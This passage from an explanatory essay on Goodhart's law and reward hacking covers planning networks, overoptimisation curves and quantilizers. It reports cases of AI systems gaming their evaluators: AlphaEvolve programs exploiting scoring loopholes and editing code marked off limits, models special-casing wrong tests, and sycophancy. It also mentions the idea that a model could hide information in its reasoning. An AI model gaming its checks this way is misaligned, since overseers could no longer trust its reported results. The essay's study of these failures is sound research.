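It is less clear how far the result extends. Sokoban and chess have exact rules and reward planning unusually well. The main Sokoban network also processes each position several times, which suits it to gradual planning. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a more ordinary type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

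### What happens in unfamiliar situations

Optimists can accept all this and still doubt that such policies are dangerous. A table of best answers has no entry for a new situation, and rules that together find the highest proxy value in familiar situations may likewise reach only ordinary values in unfamiliar ones. Chess can be used to test this, because a position can be unlike anything in training and still have a known best move.

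Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, calculated which move Leela's network would play if its processing stopped after each layer. Using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 23,601 puzzles that the network solved and 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output did not. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate, often within two of the player's moves.

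The look-ahead seemed to work normally in these positions. In 97 per cent of them, the network estimated a higher chance of winning for the right move than for the move it chose. But the right line usually involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quieter move. Sandmann and colleagues found that its later layers increasingly favoured safety. When they altered the network's activity to reduce this preference, it solved 72 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

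Caution is normally sensible in chess, and the positions in these puzzles probably never came up in training. If they had, training would have strongly favoured the right move, because Leela's search gives it 93 per cent of the weight on average. So a habit from familiar games prevailed over a higher-scoring option, much as optimists would predict.

This protection is partial, however. The network solved 89 per cent of a more general set of puzzles, most of which were also new to it. Leela's full engine also solves the forgotten puzzles if it has enough time to search. The habit that took over was caution, which training had favoured because it wins games. Sandmann and colleagues cite research on language models in which a learned tendency to agree with the user overrides correct answers present in earlier layers. That tendency, sycophancy, is itself the exploit that the designer would want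 to avoid.

The best-known failure of this kind comes from Go. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player. The opponent played badly by ordinary standards, but it steered KataGo into unusual positions where it made serious blunders. A skilled human player learned to do the same without help from a computer. Later attempts to defend Go programs, including further training on such positions, did not stop new opponents from finding ways to win.

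KataGo searches before it moves, but it uses a learned network to evaluate the positions it considers, so a blind spot in the network can also mislead the search. Optimists can fairly say that KataGo did not pursue its score effectively in strange positions, but it still lost the game. It met those positions because another system had searched for them, so a policy's lack of search gives it little protection if its opponents search.

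Suppose that in a new kind of conversation, the numerical model's hundred habits no longer make replies warmer on average, but their effects still vary as much as before. Then u averages 0 with a standard deviation of 3, and the expected goal value is 0 − 9/6 = −1.5, the same as when u averaged 6. The replies are now erratic and often cold instead of fawning, which is no longer extremal Goodhart but leaves the user no better off.

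Rules that amount to a general procedure may also carry over to new situations better than a table would. Bush and colleagues give examples of their agent forming plans in mazes with extra boxes and targets, and in mazes where walls appear and disappear. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their network only on 10-by-10 mazes, but they got it to solve a 40-by-40 maze by making the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong.

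### Reasoning models

In his essay for Conjecture, Millidge doubted that powerful search would fit into a network's single fixed-length pass, though Leela's network suggests that fifteen layers leave room for at least some look-ahead. He expected search to be easier across many passes. Developers train reasoning models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which can take thousands of passes. Such a model can propose an answer, find a fault in it and try another.

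Bush and colleagues compare their agent's revised plans to the behaviour of DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model whose developers reported "aha moments" in which it corrected itself. Sandmann and colleagues describe a reasoning model as a policy that guides a search through possible chains of thought. Reinforcement learning then makes the chains that end in a verified answer more likely. Leela's network similarly learns to predict the moves that its search will favour. In both cases, the results of one search train the network that guides the next.

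Systems gain different amounts from extra computation. Taufeeque and colleagues report that a Sokoban network solved 4.7 per cent more puzzles when it could process the opening position ten times before moving. Leela's rating rose by more than 500 points when it could search. For a reasoning model, a higher score on difficult problems would show that the extra text helps, but not that the model was choosing between the options it wrote down. It might list three possible replies and then send the one its habits would have produced anyway, just as Leela's network can find a checkmate and play something else. Researchers could test this by altering the written comparison and checking whether the answer changes, much as Bush and colleagues altered the Sokoban agent's plans. Millidge raised the possibility that a model could hide information in its text for later passes to use, which would make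 the visible reasoning incomplete.

If the comparison does determine the answer, premise 1 is false of the model, and more deliberation can reduce or increase the harm, depending on how the model scores its options. In the numerical model, a chatbot that writes a hundred drafts and sends the warmest has an expected goal value of 0.43. If it could judge which draft was best for the user and sent that one, the expected value would be almost 1.5, the highest possible.

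Habits and deliberation can also be harmful together even if neither is harmful alone. In the numerical model, the expected goal value stays positive if a chatbot's habits double the average warmth of its drafts or if it sends the warmest of ten drafts, but turns negative if both happen.

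## Simple rules inside a feedback loop

In the previous section, a hundred small habits added up within a single reply. Small effects can also add up over time, when a policy acts repeatedly and each action starts from where the last one ended. Such a policy can push the proxy to an extreme value without search or foresight.

### How a bacterium climbs

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food in this way, through a process called chemotaxis. It swims in a roughly straight line for a second or so, tumbles on the spot, and sets off in a new, more or less random direction. While it swims, it compares the current concentration of certain chemicals with the concentration a few seconds earlier. If the concentration is rising, it tumbles less often, so runs in good directions last longer. The bacterium has no map and can't tell how far away the source is, but a population of bacteria will reliably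 gather where the concentration is high.

Even a sloppy version of the rule works. Suppose a bacterium moves along a line, and each step raises or lowers the concentration by 0.1. After a step up, it keeps its direction nine times out of ten. After a step down, it picks a direction at random. If p is the long-run share of steps that go up, then p = 0.9p + 0.5(1 − p), which gives p = 5/6. The concentration therefore rises by about 0.067 per step on average, or 9 units in about 135 steps.

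The concentration is only a proxy for food. *E. coli* will also swim towards some chemicals that it can't digest.

### The numerical model with repeated steps

Suppose the chatbot in the numerical model, where a reply of warmth u has goal value V = u − u²/6, starts at u = 0 and revises its reply repeatedly. If each accepted change raises u by 0.1, the goal value after k changes is 0.1k − k²/600. This is 1.5 after 30 changes, 0 after 60 and −4.5 after 90.

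Each change affects V only slightly. The first raises it by 0.098, and the ninetieth lowers it by about 0.2. Someone who compared each draft only with the previous one might never notice a problem.

The loop also needs few suggestions to reach extreme values of u. Suppose half of the suggested changes raise u by 0.1 and the other half, which the chatbot discards, lower it by 0.1. Raising u by 9 then takes 90 improvements, or about 180 suggestions. A maximiser that drew fresh replies from the model's usual distribution would need about 4,500 of them to average u = 9. Improvements became rarer as u rose for Turner's planner, but here they stay equally common because every suggestion starts from the latest draft.

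This is a counterexample to premise 2 of the optimistic argument, that a policy without search does not push the proxy far beyond familiar values. A chatbot that discards bad changes compares two drafts, which one could call a very short search. But the bacterium's rule doesn't even do that, and it would also climb to u = 9.

The amount of harm depends on when the loop stops. The table compares four stopping conditions for changes of 0.1 and 0.3.

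| When the loop stops | Final V, changes of 0.1 | Final V, changes of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| After 30 changes | 1.50 | −4.50 |
| When u reaches 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| When V is at least 0.1 below its best so far | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| When u stops rising | never stops | never stops |

Limiting the number of changes helps only if the designer knows roughly how large each one is. Waiting until the proxy stops improving gives no protection here because u can always rise. Stopping at u = 3 works well for both sizes of change, much like the satisficer's upper limit. Measuring V directly also works, even if the measurement is fairly crude.

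The stopping condition protects the goal in these results, however simple or complex the rule is. A planner that considered thousands of revisions and stopped at u = 3 would also end with a goal value of 1.5. Without a stopping condition, even a bacterium's rule would eventually do as much damage as any maximiser.

### Language models that revise their own work

In-context reward hacking occurs when a language model's outputs come to exploit an imperfect score over repeated rounds of feedback, although its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using 23 human-written personal essays for college applications. In each of five rounds, a model acting as judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and commented on it, and the same model, acting as author, rewrote it in response.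 The researchers also hired 23 people with humanities backgrounds to score the essays by the same criteria. Three of them read each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay.

With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores. The judge then scored the revised essays much higher than the readers did, and in the last round the readers' scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the readers' scores stopped rising after the first revision or fell in the last few rounds. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and the readers rated its later essays higher again.

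The loop seems to have changed the proxy as well as the essays, a possibility the numerical model doesn't include. The judge and readers agreed on ordinary essays and disagreed on heavily revised ones, which looks like extremal Goodhart. But when Pan and colleagues gave the revised essays to the same GPT-3.5 judge without the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the readers'. The gap was also clear only when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and became statistically insignificant when they saw different numbers of rounds.

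Another team, led by Alexander Pan, looked for side effects instead. They report that when a model repeatedly revised tweets to increase engagement, the tweets became more toxic in tests with simulated users.

Newer work uses programming problems, where researchers can measure the goal more exactly. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write a program and then revise it eight times. After each attempt, the model saw one test that its program had failed. Each problem had four tests for this feedback, and the researchers made two of them wrong by swapping their expected outputs. They used a separate set of correct tests, which the models never saw, to measure whether the program worked.

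| Model | Visible tests | First program correct | After 1 revision | After 8 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | two wrong | 68.9% | 60.5% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5 | two wrong | 82.4% | 71.4% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, with extra training | two wrong | 47.0% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, with extra training | all correct | 46.6% | 51.7% | 56.9% |

In one example, a program had to decide whether a number is prime. Because of earlier feedback, it no longer counted 2 as prime. When an incorrect test treated 0 as prime, the model added a line to return that answer. Such explicit special cases were fairly rare in most models. More often, the model apparently concluded that it had misread the problem, and solved a different one.

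Claude's errors tended to accumulate, whereas GPT-5 often changed its program to satisfy a wrong test and changed it back when a correct test came up. Repeated feedback can thus compound a mistake or undo it, depending partly on the policy. Training on examples with wrong feedback also helped. A Qwen model trained this way wrote correct programs more often after eight revisions than at the start, despite the wrong tests.

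The faulty tests were wrong from the beginning, so this isn't extremal Goodhart either, but it shows why a good stopping condition is hard to choose. When two tests were wrong, the models would have done best by keeping their first program. With correct tests, stopping there would have left the Qwen model ten points lower.

Repeating an action doesn't always push the score to an extreme. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, had language models play small grid games in which the visible score differs from a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. In one game, a boat collects points on arrow tiles and should complete laps of a circuit. GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping on and off a single arrow, even after writing that it had been going back and forth. It averaged only 9.4 visible points out of about 50 possible, fewer than a model that completed laps.

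The visible and hidden scores did diverge in a game about watering tomatoes, where standing on a certain square makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini earned 13.3 visible points but only 3.4 hidden ones. Its visible score was still far below the maximum of about 55, so a policy can do badly on the goal without bringing the proxy close to its maximum.

### Systems that propose and select

In some systems, a language model makes suggestions and an outside program keeps those with the highest scores. One example is AlphaEvolve (Google DeepMind, 2025). The user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluator that runs and scores programs. AlphaEvolve passes some of the better programs to a language model, which writes altered versions. The evaluator scores these, and the best ones become starting points for later rounds. The cycle may go on for days.

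In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) mostly used AlphaEvolve to write programs that search for mathematical objects. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. Every round started from the results of earlier ones, as in the repeated-step version of the numerical model.

This can work very well. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of the 67 problems mathematicians tried it on, and matched it for 36. Google DeepMind reports that the system also found a "simple yet remarkably effective heuristic" for scheduling work in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources on average. A simple rule can thus result from a great deal of optimisation,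 so its simplicity is poor evidence that the proxy was only weakly optimised.

AlphaEvolve's users also report many exploits. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the evaluator instead of real solutions. For instance, some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but an evaluator may check only finitely many points. Cross and colleagues constructed a proxy whose maximum lay between the designer's samples, and admitted that it was unnatural. But when an evaluator has such gaps, a system that keeps the highest scorers may well find them.

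In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. They call reward hacking a frequent failure, though they don't count the cases. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluator, but one program got around this by defining its own kind of list with a different meaning of "length". A second AI system checked each experiment for known loopholes beforehand, but exploits were still common. One user said that when an experiment seemed to be doing well, it was often cheating. Most of the study's researchers work at Google DeepMind, which developed AlphaEvolve, so they had little reason to exaggerate its faults.

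*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports similar problems outside mathematics. The researchers used AlphaEvolve to design classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, and had to work out why results on held-out data lagged behind the scores AlphaEvolve was optimising. They also encountered unintended reward hacking.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes two exploits in more detail. A language model stores information about the text so far in a working memory called the KV cache, and the researchers wanted a rule for choosing which entries to keep when space is short. They used OpenEvolve, an open-source system of the same type as AlphaEvolve. In an early batch, two of four runs scored 95.6, exactly the same as the full cache, because their programs kept every entry and the evaluator didn't check how many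 they kept. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, in which the attribute that the proxy leaves out ends up at its worst value. In a later run, a program removed the limit on the number of entries, which was in a part of the code that a comment had marked as off limits.

This can happen even if the policy rarely produces exploits. Suppose each suggestion independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being an exploit, and every exploit outscores every legitimate program. Over 2,500 suggestions, the chance of at least one exploit is 1 − 0.999^2500, or about 92 per cent, and the system will keep any exploit that appears. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an exploit with an inflated score can dominate the choice of starting points, so its descendants take over the population. The paper's remedy is to have a separate AI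 agent read each program after scoring and exclude suspected exploits from later rounds.

### Stopping when the aim is to go further

A user can also tell such a system when to stop. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) mentions ending an AlphaEvolve run when the score reaches a preset threshold or when a person steps in to examine the programs. A threshold works well when the score rises in small steps, as in the numerical model, but an exploit may raise the score far above the threshold in one step. A run set to stop at 90 or above would also have stopped at 95.6, with a program that kept the whole memory. A safer rule would also reject suspiciously high scores, as the satisficer with an upper limit ignored every option above u = 3.

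The right limit may be hard to find. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studied the simpler method of sampling many replies and keeping one with a high score. In one experiment, the researchers deliberately made the proxy wrong at the top of its range. Where reward hacking occurred, they could find the amount of selection that gave the highest true reward. But they had a second scoring model to stand in for the true reward. A designer with a reliable measure of the goal could often use it in place of the proxy.

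If mathematicians trying to break a record stayed within a limit based on familiar results, they would stop before finding anything new. They can safely go beyond that limit if they can check the result itself. In one problem, AlphaEvolve found a construction, a second AI system derived a proof that it worked, and a third turned the proof into a form that a computer could verify. For a harder version of the problem, Georgiev and colleagues had to check the proof by hand. Nobody has a comparable check for whether an essay is good or a conversation has helped someone.

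### Whether the loop or the policy is the maximiser

An optimist might reply that the loop, not the policy, is the maximiser in these systems. The language model in AlphaEvolve only suggests changes to code, and another part of the system selects which ones survive. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes the system in much this way, as an outer search that follows the reward and an inner process in which the model alters programs. On this view, premise 1 remains true of the policy, and the exploits are the fault of whoever built the loop.

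This description suits AlphaEvolve better than it suits the essay experiment, which had no step that kept the highest-scoring draft. The model just rewrote the latest draft in response to comments. The scores still diverged, although it is hard to point to a maximiser anywhere in that process or in the bacterium.

The policy also affects what the loop finds. Bäuerle and colleagues think AlphaEvolve's exploits can be especially ingenious because a language model writes the changes, and random edits would be very unlikely to produce a new definition of length. Under the same wrong tests, GPT-5 recovered most of its losses and Claude did not, so the loop can't be the only cause of these failures.

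Still, the distinction matters to anyone who can remove the loop. The KV cache researchers discarded the later exploit and reported an earlier program from the same run. AlphaEvolve's users can stop a run, fix the evaluator and start again, and the language model will be no more likely to produce exploits than before, because its weights haven't changed. The remedy would not be so easy if the search happened inside the network, as it seems to in the Sokoban agent from the previous section.

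However, removing the loop may make a system much less useful, as it would for a coding assistant that revises its programs after failed tests. In other cases, nobody can remove it. If thousands of people each ask a chatbot to rewrite whichever of their posts got the fewest likes, no single person controls the result.

The effect on the goal is the same whichever part does the maximising. After 90 changes in the numerical model, V is −4.5 whether the chatbot or an outside program compared the drafts. A designer who tested the chatbot alone, on a single revision, would see V rise from 0 to almost 0.1 and conclude that its revisions were helpful. She would have to test it with the loop running, for as many rounds as people will use, to find the harm.

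## How far training moves a policy from its starting behaviour

Training is also a feedback loop, in which each update shifts the policy's behaviour a little. A language model usually begins reinforcement learning with fairly sensible behaviour, learned by imitating human text. Millidge believed premise 2 mainly because a policy without search tends to keep doing the kind of thing it did before. How much this tendency limits the harm depends on how far thousands of updates can move a policy, and on which behaviours lie within that distance.

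### Measuring the distance in nats

Researchers usually measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the trained policy P and the base policy Q from which training began:

D(P‖Q) = the sum, over all possible replies x, of P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

The measure is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely training has made a reply, averaged over the replies the trained policy gives. Its unit is the nat.

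For example, suppose a chatbot starts out giving a frank reply 90 per cent of the time and a flattering one 10 per cent of the time, and after training it gives each half the time. The KL divergence is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

The figure would be ln 10, or 2.3 nats, if the trained chatbot always flattered, and infinite if it did something the base policy never did.

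### Always doing what used to be rare

Suppose the base policy flatters the user in only one reply out of a thousand. Users rate those replies highly, and after training the chatbot flatters every time. If nothing else changes, each flattering reply is 1,000 times as likely as before, so the KL divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. A partial change gives a much smaller divergence.

| Share of replies that flatter after training | KL divergence from the base policy |
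|---|---|
| 0.1% (no change) | 0 |
| 1% | 0.014 nats |
| 10% | 0.37 nats |
| 50% | 2.8 nats |
| 100% | 6.9 nats |

6.9 nats is about ten bits, or the information in ten yes-or-no answers. The KL divergence of a whole reply is the sum of the divergences at its individual tokens, so in a reply of 500 tokens, 6.9 nats averages only 0.014 nats per token. Someone looking at the typical change in the chatbot's next-word probabilities might think training had hardly affected it.

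A small KL divergence from the base policy protects against exploits that the base policy would practically never produce, but not against those it already produces occasionally. If the base policy would give a certain reply once in 10²⁰ attempts, a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of about 46 nats from the base policy. A model trained on a large part of the internet probably produces many kinds of exploit occasionally, since the internet contains examples of most of the ways people flatter, bluff and cheat.

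Reinforcement learning also has to sample an exploit before it can strengthen it. An exploit that appears in one reply in a thousand easily meets this condition, because a training run that samples 100,000 replies will include about a hundred examples. Exploits have come to dominate the policy's behaviour in real training runs.

### Quantilizers

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, a decision rule that limits harm by staying close to a base policy. It ranks the base policy's possible actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping the actions' relative probabilities under the base policy. With q = 0.1, it chooses from the best-scoring tenth of the base policy's behaviour. MIRI suggests that the base distribution could weight actions by how likely a person is to take them. LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls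 the design more of a theoretical tool than something engineers could build.

The rule discards a share 1 − q of the base behaviour and scales up the rest by 1/q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If the harm from an action is never negative, the expected harm can't grow by more than the same factor. For q = 0.1, it is at most ten times that of the base policy. Taylor proved that no other rule with this bound achieves a higher expected score.

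If flattery is the only harm and the flattering replies score highest, the bound is exact. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 flatters in one reply out of a hundred, ten times as often as the base policy. With q = 0.001, it flatters in every reply, and the harm is a thousand times greater than under the base policy. A quantilizer's KL divergence from its base policy is ln(1/q), so this is the same 6.9-nat policy as before.

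The satisficer in the numerical model, where V = u − u²/6, is a quantilizer, because taking the first option with u above 2 is equivalent to drawing at random from all such options, which make up the top 13.5 per cent. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is 2 nats, and its expected goal value is 1.33.

In *Another view of quantilizers*, also from 2016, Taylor connects the rule to Goodhart's law. Suppose a designer knows only that the proxy doesn't overestimate the goal by much when averaged over the base policy's behaviour. The proxy could still greatly overestimate the value of a very rare action, because such an action barely affects the average. The choice with the best guaranteed result across all goals that fit her evidence is a quantilizer, or doing nothing if no quantilizer can guarantee a positive result.

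The argument assumes that the proxy is reasonably accurate about common behaviour. Ryan Carey defends a similar assumption in *When to use quantilization* (2019). He argues that a teacher writing a reward function may forget some possible failures but ought not to leave out the mistakes she often makes herself. The assumption seems less plausible for a base policy that learned from millions of strangers, since the designer may not know which mistakes they often make.

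The bound also limits harm only relative to the base policy. If the options in the numerical model change so that u averages 3, the harm term u²/6 averages 3 under the base policy and 15 under a quantilizer that picks from the top 13.5 per cent. This harm is within the bound of about 22, but the expected goal value is −6.

MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The factor of 1/q applies to each decision separately, so with q = 0.1, a sequence of twenty actions can become up to 10²⁰ times as likely as under the base policy, which is the same problem as in the feedback loop.

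### Why a trained policy has no such guarantee

A policy made of heuristics somewhat resembles a quantilizer. Training starts from the base policy's behaviour and makes the parts that scored well more common. In a familiar situation, the trained policy will probably do something that the base policy might also have done. But unlike a quantilizer, ordinary reinforcement learning has no fixed limit on how much more likely any action can become.

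Keeping the KL divergence small doesn't impose this limit. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* explains that a quantilizer restricts the largest ratio between the new and old probabilities, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. For example, a policy might take an action 1 per cent of the time that the base policy took once in a million attempts. Its KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, yet the action, and any harm from it, is 10,000 times as likely as before. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence could make any action at most 9 per cent more likely.

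Among all policies with a given KL divergence from the base, the one with the highest average u multiplies each option's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with u. In the numerical model, u has an exponential distribution under the base policy, so under this policy it has another exponential distribution with a higher mean m. The KL divergence between the two is m − 1 − ln m nats. The table compares this policy with two others at about the same KL divergence.

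| Policy | KL divergence | Average u | Expected V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Random choice from the top 20% | 1.6 nats | 2.61 | 1.31 |
| Highest of 12 options | 1.6 nats | 3.10 | 1.24 |
| Highest average u for its KL divergence | 1.6 nats | 4.00 | −1.33 |

Two of these policies are nearly twice as good as the base policy, but another at the same distance does serious harm. The harmful policy has the highest average proxy reward for its 1.6 nats, and much of that average comes from occasional replies with very large u. Real training may not find this policy, but it is the optimal solution when developers maximise the reward minus a penalty for KL divergence, as they often do.

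The size of a change in a policy's actions can also differ from the size of the change in its results. For example, a driver who turns the wheel slightly differently at one junction behaves almost as before but ends up in another town. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites a finding by Laidlaw and colleagues that penalising changes in a policy's actions can fail to prevent reward hacking. Laidlaw's group proposed penalising changes in the situations that the policy visits.

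### Measuring overoptimisation

Researchers had often seen the true quality of a model's replies fall under too much optimisation, but had rarely measured the effect carefully, because human ratings are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model, a network with 6 billion parameters that scores replies, and treated its scores as the true quality. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two replies the gold model would choose. In the terms used here, the gold score is V and a smaller model's score is U.

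They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models, using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n replies and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. The resulting KL divergence from the base policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. The reinforcement learning usually had no penalty for moving away from the base policy. Under both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

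Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to each method, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and the base policy's average score is set to zero. The constants α and β differ between methods and between reward models. Each curve's formula gives the points where it peaks and returns to zero.

| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
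| Highest at | d = α/(2β) | d = e^(α/β − 1) |
| Back to the base policy's score at | d = α/β | d = e^(α/β) |
| KL divergence there, compared with the peak | 4 times | 7.4 times |

In both curves, α represents the early gains and β the effect that eventually reverses them. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their scores held up better under optimisation. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted the results of a later experiment with n up to 60,000 (about 10 nats).

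Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. Best-of-n sampling stays close to the base policy because every candidate comes from it, so KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods. Some changes to a policy increase it without affecting the proxy or gold score, and a well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while increasing it only slightly.

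The researchers think extremal Goodhart mainly caused the fall in the gold score. Regressional Goodhart with well-behaved independent noise would slow the gold score's rise but never reverse it. They attribute the reversal to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, longer answers may always be better in that data, so the model keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps. This is their interpretation of the curves, which they didn't test separately.

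The reinforcement learning result is relevant to the optimistic argument because these policies write one reply without comparing it with alternatives, and their gold scores still fell. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but it didn't overoptimise more. The gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This gives the optimists some support, since it fits Millidge's expectation that a larger amortised system would mostly become a better model of its data. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and these models were much weaker than current ones.

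One remedy is to stop periodically and train a new reward model on the policy's latest replies, which extends the checked range to wherever the policy has gone. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by splitting a total distance d into k equal stages. If α and β stay the same and each stage starts afresh, the reinforcement learning formula gives

k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k),

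which is an improvement of βd ln k over a single stage. They didn't test this, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of stages.

The gold model is also an imperfect stand-in for people. If human raters prefer flattery, even a reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly would still be a proxy, and these experiments can't detect that kind of error.

### Selecting points and moving them

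In an informal workshop experiment, two participants tested whether altering options has a different effect from selecting good ones. They used a small neural network with ten inputs as the true value function and trained a second network on 50 of its values as the proxy. They then drew a million random points and moved each one 50 small steps in the direction that improved its proxy score. The moved points had lower true values than unmoved points with the same proxy score. Taking the best of 100 random points produced no such shortfall. Selection can only find points that random sampling produces, but small steps can reach regions where random points almost never fall.

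The effect reversed when the experimenters trained the proxy to match the true function's slopes instead of its values. So a proxy can be good for ranking existing options but poor for improving them, or the reverse. Gao and colleagues found a smaller contrast in language models. At a given proxy score, reinforcement learning at first produced lower gold scores than best-of-n sampling, but its gold score later peaked higher.

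### Errors with heavy tails

In all these cases, a larger KL divergence at least goes with a larger change in the proxy. Kwa and colleagues prove that even this relationship can fail. They write the proxy as U = V + X, where X is the error, and ask how high U can go when the policy must stay close to its base. As in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's work, the answer depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows.

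Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ under the base policy. A new policy usually behaves the same way, but with probability 10/t it gives a reply whose error is above t. Since 10/t times t is 10, this raises the average proxy score by at least 10 for any t. The table shows how far the new policy is from the base policy, and how far it would be if the error had an exponential distribution instead.

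| Level t | How often the new policy exceeds it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same proxy gain with an arbitrarily small KL divergence, by exploiting the tail more rarely but more extremely. It does no better on the goal, because it behaves almost exactly like its base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although in their theorems the goal value only falls back to the base policy's level. They prove a similar result for picking at random among options with U above a threshold, which they offer as a possible model of a satisficer. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the goal, and the goal's tail is light enough, the benefit to the goal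 eventually disappears as the threshold rises.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of the goal, and the goal has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises V without limit. Kwa and colleagues therefore checked whether two open reward models produce light-tailed scores. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, also scored 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores looked light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

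They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its probability under the language model was about e^(−1340). Producing it just 1 per cent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02. If a behaviour already occurs 0.1 per cent of the time, as flattery might, raising it to 1 per cent adds only 0.014 nats, so the KL penalty strongly discourages gibberish of this kind but does little to prevent flattery.

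Light tails alone don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that error and goal are not independent, so the features that produce high errors also make replies worse. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

In the numerical model, testing the proxy's tail would be misleading. The proxy u is exponentially distributed, so its tail is light. But the error, u²/6, is heavy-tailed, because it exceeds x with probability e^(−√(6x)). V has an equally heavy tail of bad outcomes, which cancels the error's tail in the proxy. Kwa and colleagues consider this combination possible but unusual.

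Capping the reward would stop the proxy from rising without limit, but the cap can introduce its own error. One example is a trading system that no longer accounts for very large gains and losses.

### Stopping early

If the true reward rises before it falls, a designer could stop training near the peak. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when to stop in small artificial environments such as grids, cliffs and trees. They generated true rewards at random, mixed each with another random reward to make proxies of varying quality, and optimised the proxies increasingly hard. In 19.3 per cent of experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. The fall was less severe when agents gave less weight to the future. The percentage depends on how they generated the proxies, so it is weak evidence of how often real systems will fail.

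They explain this geometrically, describing a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. All possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and the true reward and the proxy are two directions in the same space. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, where it has to turn and move along the surface. If its new direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true reward starts to fall.

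This gives a stopping rule to a designer who knows that the proxy's direction is at most, say, 30 degrees from the true reward's. While training moves within 60 degrees of the proxy's direction, it is also within 90 degrees of the true reward's, so the true reward can't fall. At 60 degrees, the proxy rises half as fast, per unit of change in behaviour, as it would if training moved straight along the proxy's direction. The designer can therefore stop when the proxy's rate of increase drops below half of its value in that direction, without measuring the true reward.

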